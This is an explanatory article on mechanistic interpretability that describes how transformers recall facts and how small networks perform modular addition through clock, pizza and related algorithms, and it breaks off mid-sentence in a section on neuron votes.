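# How transformers add numbers and recall facts, and what it takes to explain them

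## Transformers, lookup tables and the question of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research in which people study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Engineers design a transformer's layout, but nobody writes the procedure it follows. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are numbers inside it, in small steps until the outputs fit the training examples, but it doesn't explain what the finished weights do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares working this out to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Neel Nanda made the same comparison in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, and set the demanding standard of knowing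 which algorithms a network runs, including the intermediate results.

Addition and factual recall have become two of the field's standard test cases. Comparing them shows the field-wide problem of telling whether an account of a network explains the network's behaviour or only lists its outputs in another way.

### One prompt through a transformer

A competent language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) traces this prompt through Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with public weights. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes. Common words are usually one token each, but "Colosseum" is four in this model, the last of which is "um". The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned for that token during training. The embedding of "um" contains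 nothing about Rome, because many other words end the same way.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so at any point

residual stream = embedding + everything the layers so far have added.

Each layer only adds to the vector, so information from an early layer stays there unless a later one cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

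Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that a head's work splits into two separate parts. For position i, the head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i. It then adds the sum of A_ij · W · x_j over these positions to the residual stream at i, where x_j is the vector at position j and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. The weights A determine which positions the head copies from, while W determines what information it copies.

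Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, which constrains how the model can complete the Colosseum prompt. Attention heads must bring together the four pieces of the name and carry the result forward to "of", where the model predicts the next word.

An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately. It consists of units called neurons, typically four for every entry in the residual stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. The simplest such function, the ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its own output vector by the result and adds it to the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which attention moves information around and the MLP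 layers do more of the abstract processing.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If the logit for "Rome" is 3 higher than the logit for "Paris", "Rome" is e³, or about 20, times as likely. The model makes a prediction at every position, but only the one after "of" matters here. To produce another token, the model must run again on the text with the new token added.

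### Features, superposition and circuits

Researchers describe the contents of these vectors in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the vectors and neuron values it computes during a run). For example, a feature could be "this is a landmark in Italy". When several features are present at once, the vector is roughly the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and leaned towards calling a feature anything that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still listed the lack of a formal definition as an open problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

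In language models, it seems rare for a neuron to stand for just one feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons, so features have to share them. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was usually zero, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

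Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature at strength 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the two directions further off. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant removes the 0.31. If two features are on together, their false readings add up and this correction starts to fail, so superposition is useful only for features that seldom coincide. Superposition also means that someone inspecting neurons one at a time may find a jumble of unrelated properties even where the network's representation is orderly. The experiment could not settle how closely real language models resemble this toy model.

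A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example in which only two components matter when a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Real circuits are messier, and a researcher who reports one has usually shown that its components are enough for the behaviour, but not that a smaller set would fail.

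### Reading an activation and testing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that the residual stream at "um" holds the location of the Colosseum. The simplest check is probing. The researcher collects the corresponding vectors for several hundred landmarks, fits a simple classifier that predicts the country from the vector, and tests it on landmarks not used in the fitting. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations.

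Finding out what the model uses requires intervening in it. Ablation means removing or overwriting part of the network, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts, and seeing which behaviour disappears. This is imprecise, because the vector at "um" may also reflect that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a place, and erasing the vector destroys all of that information at once.

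Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and copies it into a run on a second prompt that differs in a single respect. Lincroft and colleagues replaced the layer-20 vector at "um" in the Colosseum prompt with the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model then answered "Paris". The two prompts were identical except for the landmark, so the copied vector must have contained the information that distinguishes the landmarks, and later layers must have used it.

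The choice of source prompt determines what patching tests. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest an Italian version of the sentence to find where the model represents which language the text is in, and "in the country of" to find where it represents which fact the prompt asks for. Copying a correct activation into a run that would otherwise go wrong tests whether the activation is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it in a run that would otherwise go right tests whether it is necessary. The Paris result concerns one layer, one position and one pair of prompts. Patching a single site can also miss effects that depend on several sites together, a limit that *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) works out mathematically.

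### A table with 12,769 entries

Addition modulo 113 is a good example for asking what probing and patching are for. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It works like a clock with 113 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this. It had one layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it became almost perfect on the rest.

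There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can run the finished network on all of them and record the answers in a table. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. If the network is perfect, the table predicts every output. But a person who memorized the table would still not know how the network gets 37 from 100 and 50.

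Shortening the table does not by itself explain the network. Since a + b = b + a, nearly half the entries are redundant, and dropping them reduces the table to about 44,000 bits. The formula "(a + b) mod 113" replaces the whole table with one line, but it is just the definition of the task. It would hold equally for a network that added by some procedure and for one that had stored all 12,769 answers. This network has roughly 226,000 weights, so it might have stored them.

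At the other extreme, one could print out the weights. They determine every step of the computation, but the printout would be far longer than the lookup table and no easier to understand.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to define valid and good mechanistic explanations. A valid one concerns the network itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain and makes predictions that could turn out false. A good one also compresses, by exploiting regularities in what it explains, and one of the paper's measures of simplicity is length in bits. The lookup table makes testable predictions, but it isn't a valid explanation because it refers to nothing inside the network and traces no causal chain. The printed weights supply the chain but aren't a good explanation, because they compress nothing.

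The remaining danger is that a short, attractive explanation may be wrong about the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the field's main difficulties, one of which is distinguishing accounts of a model's real computation from stories that people have imposed on it. Faithfulness is the researchers' term for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Correct answers on unseen pairs of numbers are only weak evidence of faithfulness. They rule out the possibility that the network merely stored its training examples, but many different procedures produce correct sums.

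Nanda and colleagues therefore examined the network's internal workings. They proposed that it places numbers around circles and adds them by rotation, using only a handful of frequencies (a frequency here is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 wraps around the circle). They tested this by deleting frequencies, which provided evidence that checking sums could not. Deleting the frequencies in their account reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved performance.

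A complete lookup table is impractical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly tie understanding a model to being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs.

### Two meanings of memorising

The word "memorise" causes trouble here, because people apply it both to the model and to the person studying it.

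Calling the model a lookup table means that it has stored its answers separately. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, uses modular addition to introduce the question of whether language models generalise or reproduce pieces of their training text. The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in 1981, a machine that imitates intelligent conversation using an enormous table of inputs and outputs. Philosophers call this machine *Blockhead*, and it still comes up in debates about language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the sceptical view that such models are real-world approximations of it. An obvious first test of whether a network has memorised in this sense is to try examples that were not in its training data. The small transformer of Nanda and colleagues failed this test for thousands of passes through its training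 data, answering perfectly on the pairs it had seen and poorly on others, before it began to succeed.

An investigator has memorised a model if they have recorded its outputs without knowing how it produces them. Someone who has the 12,769-entry table is in this position even though the network itself adds. Whether the investigator has memorised is independent of whether the network has. A network could store its answers in an orderly way, with one neuron for each entry, and an investigator who had found those neurons would understand it rather well.

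Calling a network "just a lookup table" causes confusion. Any function on a finite set of inputs can be written as a table, even if a network computes it by a simple rule, so the fact that such a table can be written is no evidence that the network contains one.

Arithmetic and factual recall are useful to compare because they differ in how much known examples reveal about new ones. A network that answers a few thousand addition problems correctly has, in principle, enough information to work out the others, so there is a rule that the network could learn and researchers could look for. Knowing that the Colosseum is in Rome doesn't help locate the Louvre. In a pure memorisation task, known examples give no information about new ones beyond how common each answer is, and some researchers have argued that a network solving such a task may contain nothing to find except a lookup table. Actual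 facts are slightly more predictable than that, since the sound of a name often hints at a country. Factual recall also doesn't require the model to store everything item by item. The model has to store the link between each landmark and its city somewhere specific, but it could use the same attention heads for every landmark it has learned to carry the location from the end of the name to the end of the sentence.

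## How a small transformer adds numbers by rotation

The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues receives each problem as three tokens, which are the number a, the number b and an equals sign. At the position of the equals sign it produces 113 logits, one for each candidate answer c from 0 to 112, and the candidate with the highest logit is its answer. The input contains no information about the order of the numbers, such as that 58 comes after 57 or that 0 follows 112, so the network has to learn it from about 3,830 training pairs (30% of the total). Its single layer has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Throughout training, a penalty called weight decay pulled every weight towards zero, so weights stayed large only if they reduced the network's error.

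### The algorithm

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/113. Adding b means turning by a further 2πb/113. If the total exceeds a full turn, the point wraps around to (a + b) mod 113, so no separate step has to subtract 113.

This also works if the numbers wrap around the circle k times instead of once. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so the number a is at angle wa. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network handles each frequency in three steps and then adds up the results.

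1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the two points on the circle.

2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the coordinates into those of the sum, using the school formulas
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

3. The output weights score each candidate c by
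cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).
The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

4. The network adds up the scores for a handful of frequencies, and the totals are the logits.

The embedding step is itself a lookup table. The network stores a separate vector for each number, and that vector can hold any values, including sines and cosines. But the table is small, since five frequencies need only ten values per number, or 1,130 in all. The steps after it apply the same rule to every pair.

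Scoring is also easy for a transformer. Each candidate c has its own output weights, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, and the score is a weighted sum of two quantities. Combining the coordinates is hard because it requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and most of a transformer's operations only add.

Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, a standard way to split a sequence of numbers into waves. Later work calls it the clock algorithm, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

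### An example with seven numbers

With a modulus of 7 instead of 113, the whole calculation fits on a page. If a = 3 and b = 6, the ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The number 6 sits at 308.6 degrees, with cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782. The formulas give

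cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) ≈ −0.223
sin(w(a + b)) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) ≈ 0.975.

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 sits. To score the candidate 3, multiply them by the cosine and sine of 3 and add: (−0.223)(−0.901) + (0.975)(0.434) ≈ 0.62. Doing the same for every candidate, and repeating it at frequencies 2 and 3, gives these scores:

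| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answers get the same three numbers in different orders, and these must add up to −0.5. For any wrong answer, the cosines at frequencies 0 to 6 belong to seven evenly spaced points on the circle, so they add up to zero. Frequency 0 always contributes 1, which leaves −1 for the other six. Those six form equal pairs (1 with 6, 2 with 5, 3 with 4), so taking one from each pair gives half of −1.

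### Why one frequency is not enough

Frequency 1 alone would have been enough in the example, where the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.62. With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3.2 degrees apart, and the closest wrong answers score just 1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015 less than the right one.

Choosing a different frequency only changes which wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, moving 8 numbers along means moving 14 × 8 = 112 steps round the circle, one short of a full turn. If the problem is 100 + 50, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, while 29 and 45 score 0.998. The network could in principle multiply the scores to widen this gap, but making 37 about 22,000 times as likely as 45 requires a gap of 10 between their logits, and so a multiplier of roughly 6,500. Weight decay discourages the large weights needed for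 this.

Adding a second frequency greatly reduces the scaling needed. Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 35 gives −0.990 to candidates 8 away from the answer, which cancels their high score from frequency 14. Candidates 16 away score well on both (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives them a negative score. The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the paper calls its key frequencies. With equal weights, these give the right answer a total of 5, and no other candidate gets more than about 2.6. A gap of 10 then requires multiplying the scores by only about 4. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later analysis of two-layer networks, describes the procedure as a majority vote.

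### Waves in the weights and activations

To check that the network uses this algorithm, Nanda and colleagues started with the embedding. Each of its 128 entries has one value for each of the 113 numbers. Any sequence of 113 values can be written as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies (there are only 56 because frequencies k and 113 − k give the same cosine). Arbitrary values would have spread over all 56 frequencies, but in the trained network only six frequencies had any appreciable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

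The same waves appear throughout the network. The first attention head's weight on a rises and falls with frequency 35 as the inputs change, and the first MLP neuron follows frequency 42. The logits, as functions of a and b, have only twenty sizeable components, which are the four products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b at each of the five key frequencies.

This regularity is very unlikely to arise by chance, but like a successful probe, it doesn't show that the network uses the waves to add.

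### From the neurons to the logits

Stronger evidence comes from the weights that connect the MLP neurons to the logits. The network makes little use of the residual path around the MLP layer, so Nanda and colleagues could multiply the two remaining weight matrices into a single 113-by-512 matrix that gives each neuron's effect on each candidate's logit. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, these effects should vary across the candidates c only as combinations of cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the five key frequencies, ten patterns in all.

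The map could contain up to 113 independent patterns (its maximum possible rank), but the ten predicted ones reproduce it almost completely. The remainder is under 0.55% of the map's overall magnitude.

Each pattern has a matching weighted sum of the neurons, which fixes how strongly the pattern appears in the logits. The algorithm predicts that the sum matching cos(wc) will be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). At frequency 14 the measured sum was approximately

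44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The addition formula requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. For each of the ten sums, a single term in cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation across inputs. So the network has carried out the addition by the time the signal leaves the neurons.

The paper then tested the final formula directly. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million numbers. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with just five fitted coefficients, explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the real logits with this formula also reduced the network's loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. (Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 candidates gives ln 113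 ≈ 4.73.)

The 95% fit is stronger evidence for the formula than the reduction in loss, because it compares the formula with the network's own logits, including those for wrong answers. A formula that always gave the right answer with full confidence would reduce the loss even further, but it could be entirely wrong about how this network works.

A similar formula fits networks without attention. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained such networks, with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each, on addition modulo 31 and held out 40% of the pairs. In the two networks for which they report this check, the fitted sum of waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair.

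### How the heads and neurons form products

The attention heads show one way a transformer can multiply. A head copies information from a and b to the position of the equals sign, and its two attention weights add to almost exactly 1. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a is close to ½ plus a small multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. This formula explained 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance for the four heads.

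To see why this produces a product, write x for cos(wa) and y for cos(wb), and leave out the sine terms. The head gives a the weight ½ + α(x − y) and b the weight ½ − α(x − y), where α is a constant. If it copies x from a and y from b, the result is

(½ + α(x − y)) x + (½ − α(x − y)) y = ½(x + y) + α(x − y)².

Expanding the square gives a term in xy, which is the product cos(wa) cos(wb) that the addition formula needs. The head can multiply because its attention weights and the information it copies both depend on the numbers.

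Only two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two follow frequency 42 with opposite signs and copy nearly the same information, so the varying parts of their weights cancel. Together they add stronger copies of the original waves to the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these two heads compensate.

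Most MLP neurons also specialise in one frequency, more cleanly than neurons in language models usually do. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. Each neuron's output weights specialise in the same frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons that specialise in frequency 14 affect the logits almost only through the sine and cosine patterns at that frequency. The network thus runs five largely separate calculations in parallel and combines them only in the logits.

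### Replacing and deleting parts

These findings describe the network's parts, so Nanda and colleagues also tested what happens when the parts are changed. When they replaced the outputs of the 433 neurons with the fitted quadratic formulas and left the other 79 neurons alone, loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. They then kept only the parts of the neurons' outputs that match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies, and loss fell by 77%, to 5.5 × 10⁻⁸.

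They also deleted frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any other did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

It's easy to read too much into percentage changes in such a small loss. When the researchers set the path around the MLP layer to zero, loss nearly quadrupled, to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, but accuracy was unaffected, so they reasonably treated the path as unimportant. By the same standard, the improvements of 70% and 77% don't prove much. They show only that the network can lose much of its internal activity without making mistakes.

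The deletions that hurt performance are more convincing. When Nanda and colleagues removed only the algorithm's ten weighted sums from the neurons' activity, loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing. When they kept those ten and removed everything else, loss halved. The ten directions these sums define, out of 512, are therefore both necessary and sufficient for the network's answers.

The result held in other training runs. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights each used three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks (one used 40, 44 and 53). Deleting these frequencies again made the networks worse than guessing. The algorithm also appeared in networks trained on addition modulo 53 and modulo 109.

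The fit varied between networks. One network, trained on 80% of the pairs, had only two key frequencies, 38 and 41. It was more than 99.95% accurate on unseen pairs, but the sum of cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance in its logits.

### The step inside the MLP layer

The account is also incomplete. Nanda and colleagues described the waves that enter the MLP layer and the waves that leave it, but not how the layer turns one into the other, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

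The gap matters because the two heads that multiply work at frequencies 35 and 52, so the MLP layer has to produce the products at 14, 41 and 42. A ReLU neuron can only add up its weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero, but several hundred of them together somehow closely approximate cos(w(a + b)).

The quadratic formulas for single neurons don't explain how the MLP layer works. They come from running the network on the possible pairs and fitting a curve to each neuron's outputs, so they describe what the neuron does but aren't derived from its input weights. Checking the layer this way means evaluating it on every possible input. Yip and colleagues, who later proposed an explanation of the step in a closely related network, count that as no understanding of how the layer works inside. Nanda and colleagues had replaced the table of 12,769 entries with a procedure for the embedding,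 the attention heads and the output weights, but they still relied on going through the table for the MLP layer.

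## Competing explanations of modular addition

Nanda and colleagues explained most of one network. Other researchers then trained similar networks on the same task and described them as slicing a pizza, estimating an area, taking a vote or comparing remainders. The clock and pizza accounts conflict at one point in the network, but most of the others describe different parts of the same computation.

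### Adding by finding a midpoint

In the clock algorithm, attention heads can help multiply waves in a by waves in b. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. In some of them, they removed the heads' ability to help with this multiplication by fixing the attention weights so that every head copied equally from a and b, and these networks still learned to add.

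With fixed weights, the attention layer can do little more than add the two embeddings. Zhong and colleagues proposed that the network works from the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, as do 1 and 5, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 o'clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 9. All three midpoints are therefore on the line through 3 and 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

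For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/59. The midpoint then has the coordinates

x = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)
y = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2).

The angle here is only half of w(a + b), and the midpoint can be on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. This gives

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)),

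and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Absolute values are easy for an MLP layer, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output weights then score each candidate c as they do in the clock algorithm:

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))
clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs closest to it, so their scores are almost zero. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another.

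### Telling the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed attention to one with learned attention. They first measured how each logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so changing either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. The average similarity between the two responses was 99.37% with fixed attention and 33.36% with learned attention.

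In this test, high similarity is good evidence against the clock but weaker evidence for the pizza. This is because fixed attention passes on little except a sum, so the similarity would be high whatever the later layers did with that sum.

Because of the extra factor, the logit of the right answer should depend on the difference a − b if the network uses the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the logit varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. They called this ratio "distance irrelevance". It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

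They also reduced the fixed-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time. For each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. With only one circle, accuracy dropped to 32.8% and was zero at certain differences between the two inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on this difference.

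The clock formula fits a pizza network fairly well because the two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor averages 2/π and its square averages ½, so replacing it with a constant still captures (2/π)²/½ ≈ 81% of the variance. Sager and colleagues found the same 0.81 when they fitted each formula to artificial data from the other. They concluded that explained variance alone can't separate the algorithms, so they also measured distance irrelevance. It was at least 0.976 in all their networks, which means the outputs clearly match the clock, even though these networks have no attention.

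To study the cases in between, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. Their attention rate is 0 for fully fixed attention and 1 for fully learned attention (some later papers reverse the scale). Low rates produced pizza-like networks and high rates produced clock-like ones. The change was sharp and occurred at higher rates in wider networks. But only 34% of the one-layer networks in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some others placed the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks use.

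### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this did not show how the layer does this. Yip and colleagues explained the mechanism in a fixed-attention network with 512 neurons and four key frequencies, also trained on addition modulo 59.

Each neuron responds mostly to one frequency w and has its own phase φ, the angle by which its wave is shifted. Its input is proportional to cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Its effect on the logit of candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase. This doubling held almost perfectly in the weights.

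The factor containing a − b is the same for every neuron with a given frequency, so it can be left aside for now. What remains of a neuron's contribution is the height of the curve

h(φ) = ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ)

at that neuron's phase. The phases lie roughly evenly around the circle, and the network adds up the contributions. This is the usual way to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is h(φ) and whose width comes from the size of the neuron's weights. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would be the integral

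∫ h(φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), taken from −π to π.

To see why, let θ = φ + w(a + b)/2. The first part of h becomes ReLU(cos θ), and the second becomes

cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)) = cos 2θ · cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ · sin(w(a + b − c)).

The sine term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is even and sin 2θ is odd. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) multiplied by the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ, which is ⅔. The doubled phase is needed to turn the half angle in the neuron's input into the full angle in the logits. Putting the factor back in gives the pizza score.

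When Yip and colleagues ran the network on all inputs, the neurons' sums differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also calculated upper bounds on the error from the weights alone. These bounds were between 48% and 70%, far above the true error but below the 100% at which a bound would be worthless.

They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and another 27 networks had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. In 78 of those 100, the doubled phase held well at all key frequencies. Across all 100, the error of the integral was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. The mechanism is therefore common, but a sizeable minority of networks fit it only partly.

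### Clock outputs from a pizza network

Yip and colleagues also compared the complete logits of their main network with both formulas. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula explained 86%, even though the pizza formula should have fit better because attention was fixed.

They traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker wave in the neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a multiple of

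−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logits. When a and b are nearly opposite, −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so this term supports the right answer exactly where the pizza score vanishes. For illustration, adding 0.42 times this term to the pizza score changes the overall factor from one that ranges between 0 and 1 to one that stays between about 0.42 and 0.72. Most of the dependence on a − b disappears, and the logits look like those of a clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed embeddings at doubled frequencies too, which they named accompanying pizzas, but in their network these had little influence on the final answers.

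When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the result reversed: the pizza formula fit 99% and the clock formula 85%. Someone who fitted formulas only to the full logits would have chosen the wrong algorithm for this network.

### The same disc in both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons instead. In Zhong and colleagues' version of the clock, attention has computed the sum by this point, so these inputs should lie on a circle with one position for each sum. In the pizza algorithm they should fill a disc, since a midpoint can be anywhere inside the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and found a disc in both. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of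 the variation in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency.

Their explanation starts from the observation that a neuron's input is close to

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂).

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which gives a disc. If they are unrelated, the inputs depend on the positions of a and b separately, and the possible pairs of positions on the circle form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers found a torus in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side.

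A network can add with a torus as well as with a disc. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with unrelated phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider, provided the output phase is φ₁ + φ₂. The doubled phase of Yip and colleagues is the special case in which φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. With unrelated phases, each neuron is weak at a different value of a − b, so the weaknesses average out across neurons. The logits then resemble the clock formula without any attention head doing multiplication.

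Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared hundreds of trained networks by the inputs to which their neurons respond most strongly. On a statistical measure of distance, networks with fixed attention were 0.02 to 0.03 from those with learned attention, while both were 0.17 to 0.21 from the networks with side-by-side embeddings. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

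Their own results suggest a somewhat weaker conclusion. In the networks with learned attention, a few neurons also received a wave in a + b, which attention must have produced. When the researchers repeated the gradient test, the two designs overlapped but were 0.78 apart on the same kind of measure, a difference they call very strong. So learned attention does some multiplying, as two of the heads in Nanda and colleagues' network did, but the neurons do most of it. The disc is also consistent with the main finding of Nanda and colleagues, who found the finished sum in the neurons' outputs, because the pizza algorithm puts it there as well.

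### Votes and remainders

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues asked how the errors of individual neurons cancel. They trained networks without attention on addition modulo 23, with 512 ReLU neurons that together covered all 11 possible frequencies. For the mathematics they replaced ReLU with squaring. A neuron with phase φ then contributes to candidate c in proportion to

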